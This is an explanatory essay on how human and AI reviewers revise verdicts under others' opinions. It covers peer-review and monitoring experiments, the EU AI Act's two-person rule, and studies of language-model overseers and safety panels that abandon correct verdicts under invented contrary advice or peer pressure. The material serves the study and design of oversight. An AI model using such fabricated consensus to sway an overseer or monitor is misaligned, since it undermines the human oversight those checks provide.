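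Experts also respond to other people's scores, even when those scores come without reasons. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran a field experiment in a competition for research proposals, described in *Social Influence among Experts*. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to score 47 proposals from 1 to 8. After entering a score, most reviewers saw a range, such as "2–5", that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores and, where the scale allowed, chose at random whether they were higher or lower than the reviewer's own. Everyone was anonymous, so nobody had to worry about offending a colleague.

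Reviewers who saw the invented scores revised their own in 47.1% of reviews. A control group saw only its own scores again and revised none of its 30 reviews. Nearly all the revisions went towards the invented scores, and 87% were by a single point. Small revisions can still change who wins when the competition is close. The organisers used the original scores for the awards, but Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that only two of six winners would still have won under the revised scores.

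Some reviewers revised much less than others:

- Reviewers in the top tenth by citation record revised about 24 percentage points less often than others.
- Men revised about 13 points less often than women. The difference was larger in fields with few women and disappeared where about 60% of the reviewers were women.
- Reviewers who had given very low scores raised them 24% of the time, while those who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time.

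It made no difference whether the scores supposedly came from the reviewer's own discipline or another one.

The invented scores contained no information about the proposals, so the experiment measures influence and can't show whether real scores would have made the reviewers more accurate. It does show that a procedure which formally treats everyone equally can give stubborn people more say. That would be useful if the stubborn reviewers were also the best ones, but a reviewer's citation record was almost unrelated to how close their first score was to the average of the other reviewers' scores (a correlation of 0.06). Closeness to the average is a crude measure of quality, so the most cited reviewers may still have had better judgment.

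Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, added a second competition, with $250,000 in awards, and analysed the two together. Reviewers lowered their scores by 0.73 points on average after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.46 after seeing higher ones. Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism is more influential than praise. This is less clear among reviewers who had given middling scores, the only ones who could have been shown either higher or lower scores. Relative to similar reviewers who saw scores close to their own, they lowered their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. Much of the overall difference may therefore come from the extremes of the scale, where harsh reviewers seldom raised their scores but enthusiastic ones often lowered theirs.

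In the second competition, about 85% of the explanations reviewers wrote after seeing scores lower than their own concerned the proposal itself, usually its weaknesses, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. Reviewers who saw scores like their own more often wrote that they were confident or that others agreed with them.

If engineers behave in the same way, a colleague's objection will make them look harder for flaws, which could be useful, but an approval will reassure them without making them look again. A company could keep the extra scrutiny with less risk of false reassurance by collecting every verdict first and then showing the engineers only the objections, each with the line of code or failing test behind it. It should also keep a record of the original, independent verdicts.

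### Discussion until everyone agrees

An experiment on grant applications in Finland, published by Fogelholm and colleagues in 2012, found that discussion among reviewers had no advantage over scores alone, even though it lets reviewers explain their objections. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes how they divided 30 reviewers into two panels with matching expertise and had both panels assess the same 65 applications. Two members of each panel scored every application separately on a six-point scale. The panel then discussed it and agreed on a final score.

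If discussion corrects individual mistakes, the two panels should agree with each other more after discussing an application than if each had averaged its two original scores.

| How each panel reached its score | Panels differed by two points or more | Panels agreed on whether to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion to agreement | 26% | 64.6% |
| Average of two separate scores | 14% | 69.2% |

The results overstate the advantage of averaging. An average of two scores is less often extreme, so large gaps between averages are rarer even if the panels are no better at recognising good applications. The gap in funding decisions was only three of the 65 applications. Both methods scored 0.23 on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, which is low. Two panels can also agree and both be wrong. The fairest conclusion is that discussion took a lot of time without visibly improving consistency.

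The panels' agreed scores were also lower on average than the members' separate scores. Like the reviewers who saw invented scores, the panels seem to have given more weight to faults than to strengths. This is a drawback when choosing ambitious research but may be an advantage when checking software.

Discussion can also make people less open to a critic outside the group. Minson (2012), in *The Cost of Collaboration*, reports an experiment with Jennifer Mueller in which people made numerical estimates alone or in pairs, saw other people's estimates and could then revise their own. The experiment had 252 participants (Association for Psychological Science, *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*). Pairs gave the outside estimates a weight of about 0.20, compared with about 0.32 for individuals. Members of pairs were more confident in their estimates, which statistically accounted for the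 difference, but they were no better at telling whose estimate was closer to the truth. Their final answers would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the outside estimates as much weight as individuals did.

Other psychologists objected that pairs are right to give an outsider less weight. If a pair's estimate combines two independent opinions, one more person should get a third of the weight rather than half. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the two opinions were not independent, because the pairs had talked before either member committed to an estimate. The pairs' joint estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, while averages of two people who had worked separately were off by 34.4. Minson and Mueller calculate that the pairs should have given a lone outsider a weight of about 0.53. The pairs gave 0.20, which is too low even if the right weight is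 one third.

The small groups described earlier, who talked after an AI debate, also became more confident without becoming more accurate. A company that wants its engineers to discuss difficult changes should therefore have each of them record a verdict and read the critic's comments before the discussion starts. Once two engineers have talked each other into approving a change, the critic's comments will probably do less to change their minds.

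### A second reader and an arbiter

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram and ask a third, or a panel, to decide when the two disagree. In code review, two engineers could read every change, and a senior engineer could settle disagreements.

If two engineers with the usual error rates reviewed the same 1,000 changes, the arbiter would receive 172 of them, including 96 flawed ones. An arbiter who reads them afresh, and is no better than the other two, produces the same result as a majority vote of three, since the arbiter's verdict always breaks a tie. The company gets that result with 172 extra readings instead of 1,000.

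An arbiter can do better than a third voter by examining the objection. If the arbiter upholds 80% of the justified objections and 20% of the unjustified ones, the procedure catches 109 of the 200 flawed changes and rejects 17 sound ones. Accuracy is 89.2%, higher than under any of the voting rules above.

No arbiter can catch the 72 flawed changes that both engineers approve, because the arbiter sees only disagreements. If the second engineer can see the first one's verdict, copies it half the time and judges independently otherwise, that number rises to 96 and the arbiter receives half as many disagreements. The company might take the drop as a sign that its engineers have become more consistent.

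An AI system can replace one of the two readers. It will not copy the engineer if it runs separately, but the arbiter may trust a colleague's judgment over the AI's, or the reverse. A record of how often the arbiter overrules each reader would not show whether those decisions were right. To find out, the company has to follow up the objections the arbiter dismissed, as a screening programme can by checking which women later develop cancer. It also needs to recheck a random sample of the changes both readers approved, since these never reach the arbiter.

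### When people share the checking

The calculations so far assume that people work as hard with a colleague as they do alone. Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group. It can lower everyone's accuracy even if nobody sees anyone else's verdict, because just knowing that someone else is also checking can make a reviewer try less hard.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment with 48 people who worked alone and 48 two-person crews. The participants, all students, flew four simulated flights with an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six other times.

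Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If two people had each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 0.6 times out of six. The test put crews at some disadvantage, though, because the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems and only the pilot could press the buttons.

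Skitka's team also tried three kinds of training. People told they could check the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and people told they must check them followed 3.31. Those who also learned about the typical errors people make with automated aids, and how to avoid them, followed only 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. The training did not reduce the number of missed events. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect.

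This experiment did not record how often each person checked the gauges, so it can't show whether crew members put in less effort. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants supervised a simulated chemical plant, where an automated system made 144 diagnoses that they could check against the raw data. Half believed they were solely responsible for the checking. The others believed they shared it with the person at the next workstation and that only the team's result counted.

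People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those who thought they had a partner checked 85. People who thought they had a partner checked slightly less as the 48-minute session went on, whereas those working alone checked slightly more. Between them, the two members of each pair checked an average of 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both had checked as often as people working alone and had skipped diagnoses independently at random, they would have covered about 137. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the partner. The automated system never failed during the experiment, so the results show how much people checked but not how well they detected errors.

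*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) covers two later experiments in which the system did fail. People who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined result was no better than one person's. But when participants expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

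Whether a 25% drop cancels out the benefit of a second person depends on how difficult the task is. Let p be the share of failures that someone finds alone. Two people who each find 0.75p, with independent errors, together find

1 − (1 − 0.75p)² = 1.5p − 0.5625p²

If working in a pair makes each reviewer less careful, so that each catches a quarter fewer failures than they would alone, the pair can still catch more than one reviewer working alone. Assuming their misses are independent, this holds as long as a lone reviewer would catch less than about 89% of failures. Above that level, adding a second reviewer makes the result worse. For example, two engineers who would each catch 40% of flawed changes alone would each catch 30% when paired, and together they would catch 51%. If both kept up their full effort, they would catch 64%.

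Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

People may also make less effort when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), participants inspected products after learning that they were in a team with a robot, whose work they could see. They found fewer defects than people who worked without the robot, according to an interview with the researchers in Robohub's *do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*. The researchers expect motivation to fall further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. An engineer who knows that an AI critic has already approved a change is in a similar position.

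A company can give engineers individual feedback by occasionally including a change with a known flaw among those they review and telling each engineer whether they caught it. This costs much less than adding a third reviewer, and the experiments suggest it may do more good.

### Four reviewers and one AI critique

Reviewers who work separately and diligently can still lose most of their independence if they all start from the same AI critique. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tried this arrangement in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, using one borderline paper that had already received four ordinary reviews. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique of the paper without scoring it. Four people then assessed the critique, noted what they disagreed with or found missing, and formed their own judgments.

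| | Scores | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 | 5.75 | 5 points |
| Reviewers given the AI critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 | 1 point |

All four reviewers with the critique found the work easier than ordinary reviewing, and only two of them chose to consult the paper itself.

This is one small case. Four other people might have given similar scores without the critique, and nobody knows what score the paper deserved. The critique may have helped everyone see the paper more accurately. Wang and colleagues claim only that the procedure is workable. But the case shows a problem that would be easy to miss in a larger system, because an editor who receives 5, 5, 5 and 6 will feel surer than one who receives 3, 6, 6 and 8.

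How much surer the editor should feel depends on how strongly the reviewers' errors are correlated. Suppose each of n reviewers makes errors with variance s², and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r. The variance of their average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

which is the same as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers would have. Four reviewers with uncorrelated errors count as four. At a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.6 reviewers, and at 0.9 as about 1.1. The similar scores in this case don't reveal the correlation, since people who are all close to the truth also give similar scores.

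A shared critique can make a group of reviewers less likely to catch a flaw, even if the critique is better at finding flaws than any one of them. Suppose four engineers each have a 40% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If they all rely instead on a critique that mentions such flaws 70% of the time, each engineer may become much better at catching the flaw, but the chance that anyone catches it falls to 70% at most. If two of the four also read the code for themselves, that chance can rise to 89%.

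A company could therefore give the critique to only some of its engineers, or show it to all of them after they record their verdicts. Wang and colleagues' design includes a separate track in which people write the critiques and an AI system scores them and checks their evidence. Neither track has access to the other's work in progress, and a senior editor, called an area chair, weighs the results of both. This keeps the tracks somewhat independent, but people who share a critique within one track may still count as little more than one reviewer.

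### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a second human opinion for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

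Since both people have to confirm the match, either can block it. This suits situations where acting on a false match, for instance by detaining the wrong person, is worse than missing a true one. Suppose each person would wrongly confirm 20% of the system's false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 4% of them. If the second person copies the first half the time, both confirm 12%, so the rule's most important requirement is that they confirm the match separately. The second person should not know what the first decided, or even whether the first has decided.

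Even when the two people work separately, the system can influence them both. They look at the same pair of images, which the system selected because the faces resemble each other, and they may see the same similarity score, which can sway them both as a shared critique would. Hiding the score until each person has recorded a verdict would remove part of this common influence, but both could still make the same mistake about a close lookalike.

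The article also leaves open what happens if one person confirms the match and the other does not. If the organisation may then ask a third person and act on two confirmations out of three, a majority vote replaces the veto. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the share of false matches that get through rises from 4% to about 10%. An organisation that wants the full protection of the rule should treat a single refusal as final unless new evidence appears.

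None of the experiments on shared checking involved biometric identification, but they give reason to doubt that a second person's approval adds much by itself. Students in Skitka's experiment did not benefit from a second crew member or a reminder to verify, and in the later experiments pairs did better than individuals only when each member expected personal feedback. An organisation could provide that feedback by mixing known false matches into ordinary work and recording how many each person confirms. The same records would show how often both people confirm the same false match, and so whether the second person catches errors that the first misses.

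## When the overseer is a language model

AI systems produce more work than people can check, so companies increasingly let other models make the final decision. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, grades AI answers by a majority vote of three models. The payment company could let a model approve routine code changes and have a critic object to any that look wrong. The critic would have to change a model's decision rather than an engineer's, and models respond to disagreement differently from people.

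### A judge-advisor experiment on models

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used models as the judge. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. Gemma first chose between two answers, such as whether a town's latitude is 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second prompt then described another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, whose answer was the same as Gemma's, the opposite, or left blank. Gemma then gave a final answer.

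The researchers made up the advisor, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. They could also control whether Gemma had access to its own first answer. The second prompt either showed that answer or replaced it with "xx", and Gemma had no other record of it. Experimenters can't withhold a person's own earlier answer in this way, because the person may remember it.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Almost all the changes followed contrary advice. After such advice, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time with its first answer shown and 85.0% of the time with it hidden. When Gemma could see its first answer and no advice contradicted it, it never changed. With the first answer hidden and no advice given, the averages imply that it changed about 12% of the time, because it was answering again.

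### One update with Bayes' rule

Many of the switches were sensible, since some advisors were supposedly right 90% or 100% of the time. To see whether Gemma switched too readily, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, after adjusting those probabilities to match its actual accuracy.

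Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an advisor with 70% accuracy picks the other one. If the model is right, the advisor has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If the model is wrong, the advisor is right, which happens 70% of the time. The chance that the first answer is right is now

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 / 0.400 = 56%

The model should become much less confident but keep its answer. If the advisor had agreed, the same calculation would give 0.525 / 0.600, or 87.5%.

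With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal reasoner after contrary advice, but only 1.10 times as much after agreeing advice. At those average rates, disagreement would lower the example model's confidence in its first answer from 75% to about 27%, and the model would switch answers. Agreement would raise that confidence to about 89%.

The ratios varied from question to question, so 27% is only an illustration. But Gemma's actual switches show the same problem. An ideal reasoner switches only if the advisor's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma usually switched unless it was almost certain:

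| Stated accuracy of contrary advice | Ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never switches | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing on a two-way question, usually overturned Gemma's answers when Gemma was up to 77% confident in them.

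This is close to the opposite of egocentric discounting. In the example, the advisor's view amounts to a 30% chance that the first answer is right. Moving from 75% to the correct 56% gives the advice a weight of 0.42. A person who gave it the average human weight of 0.39 would end at about 57%. Moving to 27% gives it a weight of nearly 1.1, which is more than the weight of 1 that fully adopting the advisor's view would give it.

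### Attachment to the first answer

Gemma did resemble people in favouring its own answer. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. People also favour a number more when they believe it is theirs, as the label-swapping experiment by Soll and Mannes showed.

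*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* finds the same tendency to favor their own answers in six more recent models. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence.

Hiding the first answer removes the model's attachment to it, but that attachment also offsets the model's overreaction to advice. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was shown. Errors in individual cases can cancel out in these averages, so they don't prove that showing the answer leads to better decisions. They do suggest that hiding it could make an overseer too quick to abandon a correct verdict.

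The other models Kumaran and colleagues tested mostly behaved in a similar way:

| Model | Switched after contrary advice, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer shown | Size of update after contrary advice, compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

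GPT-4o was the main exception among these four, because seeing its first answer barely reduced the effect of contrary advice. A small DeepSeek model did not use advice sensibly, since it changed its answer more often when the advisor agreed (47.2%) than when the advisor disagreed (33.7%).

### A lower threshold or better judgment

An overseer that rejects more code after hearing from a critic may have become better at recognising flaws, or it may just be rejecting code on less evidence. Suppose a model reviews 100 sound and 100 flawed code changes and rates the risk of each as low, medium or high. It rates 70 of the flawed changes and 10 of the sound ones as high, and 20 of each as medium. At first it rejects only high-risk changes. After hearing from the critic, it could start rejecting medium-risk changes too, or it could learn to rate the risk more accurately, for instance by running the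 code.

| | Flawed changes rejected | Sound changes rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects high risk only | 70 | 10 | 80% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Rejects medium risk too | 90 | 30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Rates risk more accurately | 80 | 5 | 87.5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

Lowering the threshold catches 20 more flaws but rejects 20 more sound changes. Better ratings reduce both kinds of error. Signal detection theory measures the two separately:

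d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here the hit rate is the share of flawed changes that the overseer rejects, the false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it rejects, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the overseer separates sound from flawed work better, and a lower c means it rejects more readily. A company that only wants the overseer to reject more readily doesn't need a critic, because it can tell the overseer to reject anything doubtful.

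### When a record of the work makes an overseer suspicious

AI systems often submit an answer with an account of how they checked it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an account changes a model overseer's threshold for accepting an answer or its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Five models judged restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria, such as a low price and good service. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that broke exactly one criterion. The overseer always saw customer reviews, including one that exposed the violation.

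The researchers varied only the presentation. The overseer saw a four-step summary of the assistant's work, a detailed account of each check, a detailed account with an added claim that the assistant had double-checked the criterion in question, or no record at all. In half the cases, labels showed which restaurant each review described. With three repetitions, this produced 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

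A reassuring record might be expected to make the overseer accept bad recommendations. Instead, it made the overseers reject more good ones. These are the results without labels on the reviews:

| Record shown | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
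| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with double-check | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers became more likely to judge a recommendation bad, but not clearly better at telling bad recommendations from good ones. They caught almost every bad recommendation in every condition, so d′, which measures that ability, depends on a handful of misses and can't reveal a small change. The experiment also can't show whether a polished record would hide an error that the evidence did not expose.

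Much of the problem came from showing the reviews without labels. Without them, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for wrongly rejecting a recommendation were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated this complaint and greatly reduced false alarms. But even with labels, three of the five models rejected more good recommendations as the record grew longer. They seemed to treat every claim in the record as needing proof.

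The models differed greatly. Without labels, the most detailed record increased the false alarm rate from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, but from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Neither Claude trend was statistically significant. Qwen3-Next was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so a company could not have used its confidence to find the mistakes.

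Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the outputs are flawed, the detailed record is worth showing only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. In the code-review workload, where 200 of 1,000 changes are flawed, showing the record would prevent about 3 missed flaws and cause 168 more false alarms at the same rates, so a missed flaw would have to be about 60 times as bad. The company would usually do better to remove the coding system's description of how careful it was before the overseer sees the code, and to attach each test result to the function it concerns.

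### Disagreement from other models

Several studies from 2026 gave models the answers of invented peers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer questions, then showed them six peers' answers. The models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones when the peers disagreed among themselves, and 62.9% when all six peers were wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers disagreed and 51.5% when all six were right, a smaller increase.

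Question difficulty may explain part of this gap, because models tend to get harder questions wrong in the first place, and bare answers gave them little help in solving those. Models also varied widely around the average. When peers were wrong, one model abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and another abandoned 18.4%.

Prompts that help a model resist wrong suggestions can also make it reject more correct ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 models with four peers who all gave the same answer. Wrong peers overturned 22.8% of right answers on a broad test of knowledge and 71.0% on a test of obscure facts. The researchers then tried five prompts intended to reduce this effect, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer. The prompt that best protected right answers preserved 7.9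 percentage points more of them on the knowledge test, but it also reduced acceptance of correct suggestions by 15.3 points. A prompt written to favour neither side had the same kind of trade-off.

These prompts moved the threshold for changing an answer. Asking a model to work through the question step by step before answering did better, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the model could often derive the answer and so had some evidence that didn't come from its peers. In those subjects, the model kept 7.2 points more of its right answers and accepted 9.6 points more of the correct suggestions. Neither measure improved significantly on recall questions.

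Code review should often allow this kind of check, since the overseer can trace what a function does or run it. Hussain and Nielbo expect tools to help more than reasoning alone, although they did not test tools. Merely sounding certain won't help a critic. When the four wrong peers said they were certain, they overturned 18.6% of right answers on the knowledge test, compared with 22.8% when they stated their answer plainly. Adding a one-line reason for the wrong answer raised the figure to 24.9%.

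The source's label also affects how often a model defers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models wrong answers that seven peers all agreed on. The models adopted 13.3% of these answers when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect. Step-by-step reasoning halved the rate for unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the difference between groups. A company gains nothing from telling the overseer that a critic belongs to its own model family, and the overseer may then defer for no good reason.

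### Panels that all see the same objection

A company might hope a panel of models would outvote a member that gives in too easily. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six models whether content was harmful, then inserted a message in which six invented peers either said nothing useful or all gave the wrong verdict.

| What the models saw | Average false alarms, single model | False alarms, majority vote |
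|---|---|---|
| No message | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Peers who gave the wrong verdict | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting helped when most models were right about a typical item, but it made results worse once the shared message had misled most of them. The models switched their verdict 75% of the time when pushed to flag content they had considered safe, but only 17% of the time when pushed to clear content they had considered harmful. If models treat code the same way, a critic that objects only to approved changes pushes the overseer towards rejection, the verdict it more readily switches to.

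Model judges make many of the same mistakes even without a shared message. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate that ten such judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A company that uses a panel of models should collect each model's verdict before any model sees a critique, as it would with engineers.

### How far the older results carry over

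Kumaran and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and most of the later peer experiments used small or medium-sized models that anyone can download. None of these studies tested the strongest systems of late 2026. Newer models do not seem reliably steadier. In a small test of four OpenAI models, with about 40 harmless items per data set, Hu and Qu found that wrong peers changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdict every time and GPT-4o mini's 78% to 95% of the time. The rate was 8% to 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, but 12% to 58% for the newer GPT-5.4 mini.

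A model's ability on the task is a better guide than its size to whether it will give up a right answer. Among Hussain and Nielbo's models, those that knew more gave up fewer right answers on the knowledge test, while the number of parameters made no difference. The more accurate models were also less willing to accept correct suggestions. A more capable overseer will therefore probably resist more false objections to code it understands, but it may also dismiss more true ones.

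*DERELAB* (2026) provides some evidence of this second problem. It tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information undermines it. About 95% of the time, GPT-5 mini recognised that the information weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right revised answer only about 20% of the time. An extended reasoning mode reduced the bias in another model. These were logic problems with no peer or advisor, so the result doesn't contradict Kumaran and colleagues'. Together, the two results show that a model can overreact to another model's verdict and still underreact to evidence.

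The older findings are therefore a reasonable guide to what might go wrong, but not to how large the effects will be, so the company has to measure those in its own overseer.

### Arranging the review

The overseer should examine the code, run any tests and reach a verdict before it sees the objection. The company should save this first verdict but can leave it out of the prompt for the second decision, or present it as another model's, so that the overseer doesn't favor it for being its own. Hiding the verdict may also make the overseer accept the objection too easily, so the company should try both showing and hiding it.

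It also helps to ask the overseer to assess the objection before deciding. In *Under the Influence* (2026), models that had to rate the value of advised actions on a scale from −1 to 1 gave helpful advice an average of 0.54 and malicious advice −0.47. They could tell the two apart but tended not to unless asked.

The company should state the critic's accuracy in the prompt, since Kumaran and colleagues' models switched more often when the advisor was described as more accurate. In the earlier workload, the critic was right about 755 of the 880 changes it examined, or 86%, but only 49% of its objections were correct. The prompt should give the 49% figure, because an overseer that reads "86% accurate" beside an objection will probably give that objection far too much weight.

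The company can also use ordinary software to combine the overseer's first confidence with the critic's record by Bayes' rule, rather than asking the overseer to revise. Criticism then doesn't shift the result more than the critic's record justifies. This works only if the overseer's confidence is meaningful and the critic's errors are independent of the overseer's.

Asking a model how sure it is may not be enough. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models tested without extended reasoning, a right answer received higher stated confidence than a wrong one in 53% to 65% of random pairs, where 50% is chance. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were higher for the right answer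 in 62% to 80% of pairs. Some model providers do not let customers see these probabilities, in which case the payment company would have to measure how often the overseer is right at each level of stated confidence.

Finally, the company should test the overseer with false objections to sound code and true objections to flawed code. Suppose one overseer changes its decision after 5% of false objections and 10% of true ones, and another does so after 20% and 80%. The first would do better on a test with only false objections. But with the 95 false and 90 true objections in the earlier workload, the first would make 9 beneficial and about 5 harmful revisions, and the second would make 72 beneficial and 19 harmful ones.

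The test also needs the usual control, in which the overseer reconsiders its decision without seeing an objection. In Hu and Qu's experiment, false alarms rose by 20 points when the models answered again after a message from peers who gave no opinion.
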